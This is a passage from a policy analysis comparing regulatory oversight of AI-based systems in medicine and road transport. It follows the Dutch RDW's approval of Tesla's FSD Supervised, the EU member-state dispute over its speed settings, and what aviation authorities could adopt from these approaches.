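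Change control plans work poorly for a device that relies on a rented general-purpose model. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. But a plan still has to describe what will change. A company that uses a rented model to draft X-ray reports can plan changes to its own instructions and filters. It can't describe the developer's next model, because it may not exist yet.

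The company could promise to switch models only if the new one passes a fixed set of tests. The FDA might well find this too broad, since a new model can fail in ways that tests for the old one don't cover. As with the air traffic control assistant, the safer course is for the company to keep one version of the model and submit a new application before replacing it.

The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so it may have no authority when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot.

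### Road transport: sharing one country's approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, and sensors check that they do. Because the system didn't fit existing European rules, Tesla used a procedure for new technology. Traficom, the Finnish transport authority, says applicants must show at least the same level of safety as the current rules provide.

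RDW, the Dutch authority, had no American certificate to build on, unlike EASA when it validates a Boeing. RDW points out that carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the government checks them afterwards. European cars also run different versions of the software than American ones. RDW therefore became the first authority to examine in advance a product that the United States had never had to approve.

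RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW's staff spent over 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs. They compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. Because RDW could judge how the car drove, it didn't need to know how Tesla trained the model.

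After the approval, RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define in its explanation.

This is weak evidence about fatal crashes. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so average driving over the same distance would cause about 0.12 deaths. Even a system five times as dangerous would have had a 55% chance of causing none. Less serious crashes are more common and could give RDW better evidence, but outsiders can't check that evidence because RDW keeps commercially sensitive information confidential.

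In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators safety figures that independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, and its account of the European data answers part of the criticism. That account would be more credible if RDW published the comparison.

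Emails that Reuters obtained in October raise a different concern. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Fred Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and that a week later an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how to reduce the effort. RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely. When Tesla objected to a meeting about software updates, an employee replied that RDW didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details".

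European authorities normally charge applicants for the work. But a carmaker can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, and an authority known for being difficult may lose the next application. The emails show why other countries shouldn't accept an approval without looking at the work behind it, although they don't show that RDW approved an unsafe system.

Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval, wait for a vote of all 27 states or oppose the system:

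- **May.** Lithuania and Estonia had authorised it, and Belgium and Greece were preparing to, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*.
- **June.** Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*).
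- **September.** The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued that the speed function broke UN and EU rules. France said it would run its own tests.
- **October.** Germany backed EU approval, having asked Tesla to rename the system and limit speeding to 10%.
- **November.** RDW approved both changes, and Finland recognised the Dutch approval.
- **December.** France said it would vote yes.

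The dispute over speed shows what the other countries added. RDW had approved a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%, so it could do 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. On 3 November RDW cut this to 10%, or 88 km/h on the same road. The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Two weeks later RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (San Vicente, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, 2026).

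Tesla had a strong reason to give way. EU approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third, so if both had voted no, nearly every other country would have had to vote yes. A rejection would also cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

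The vote, due on 15 December, will decide one company's application, and a yes would also oblige the Commission to start adapting the general rules on driver assistance. ETSC complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that officials discuss these matters in private and that safety groups have no formal way to ask questions.

RDW assessed the changes in the November update, decided that the existing approval still covered them, and notified the nine other countries that had accepted the approval. This process is quick, and it worked well for an update that made the system more cautious. An update that changes how the car drives would be harder to handle this way, because a retrained model may behave differently on roads where RDW tested the old one.

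### What aviation could copy

| | Finance | Medicine | Road transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority can see | The supplier's records, incidents and premises | Test results, a description of the training data and planned changes | Its own road tests, the maker's data and monthly reports |
| What it can stop | Banks' use of the supplier | Sale of the device | Use of the system on its roads |
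| Updates | No approval needed | Covered changes need no new application | The lead authority assesses important changes and tells the others |
| Where it fails | Model developers it hasn't designated, and attackers | Devices whose maker doesn't control the model | Rare accidents, secret evidence and pressure on the lead authority |

A change control plan is the easiest feature for an aviation authority to adopt. The supplier of the air traffic control assistant could get advance approval for new abbreviations, extra airports and stricter checks on the summaries. Since the authority can already choose which changes to review, such plans would probably need guidance from EASA but no new law. The plan shouldn't cover a new version of the American model, which would still need its own tests and review.

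Monthly reports would also be simple to require, because an authority can usually make them a condition of approval. They should include the numbers of both summaries and errors, so that the authority can calculate an error rate.

Sharing approvals would add little for aircraft, since EASA already certifies designs for the whole EU. It could help more with air traffic control, where national authorities approve many changes to the systems that controllers use. These authorities could exchange test cases and results under a voluntary agreement. Giving them a binding vote on each other's approvals would require the European Parliament and member states to amend the main aviation regulation.

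Direct oversight of AI suppliers would need the same kind of amendment, because a model developer generally holds no aviation approval that an authority could suspend. As a smaller step, the Commission could change its detailed rules to require airlines, airports and air traffic providers to register the AI models they depend on. Until then, a national authority can ask them for a list of those models and insist that their contracts give it access to suppliers. Even if developers refuse that access, the authority could use the list to count how many control centres would lose a tool if one model became unavailable.
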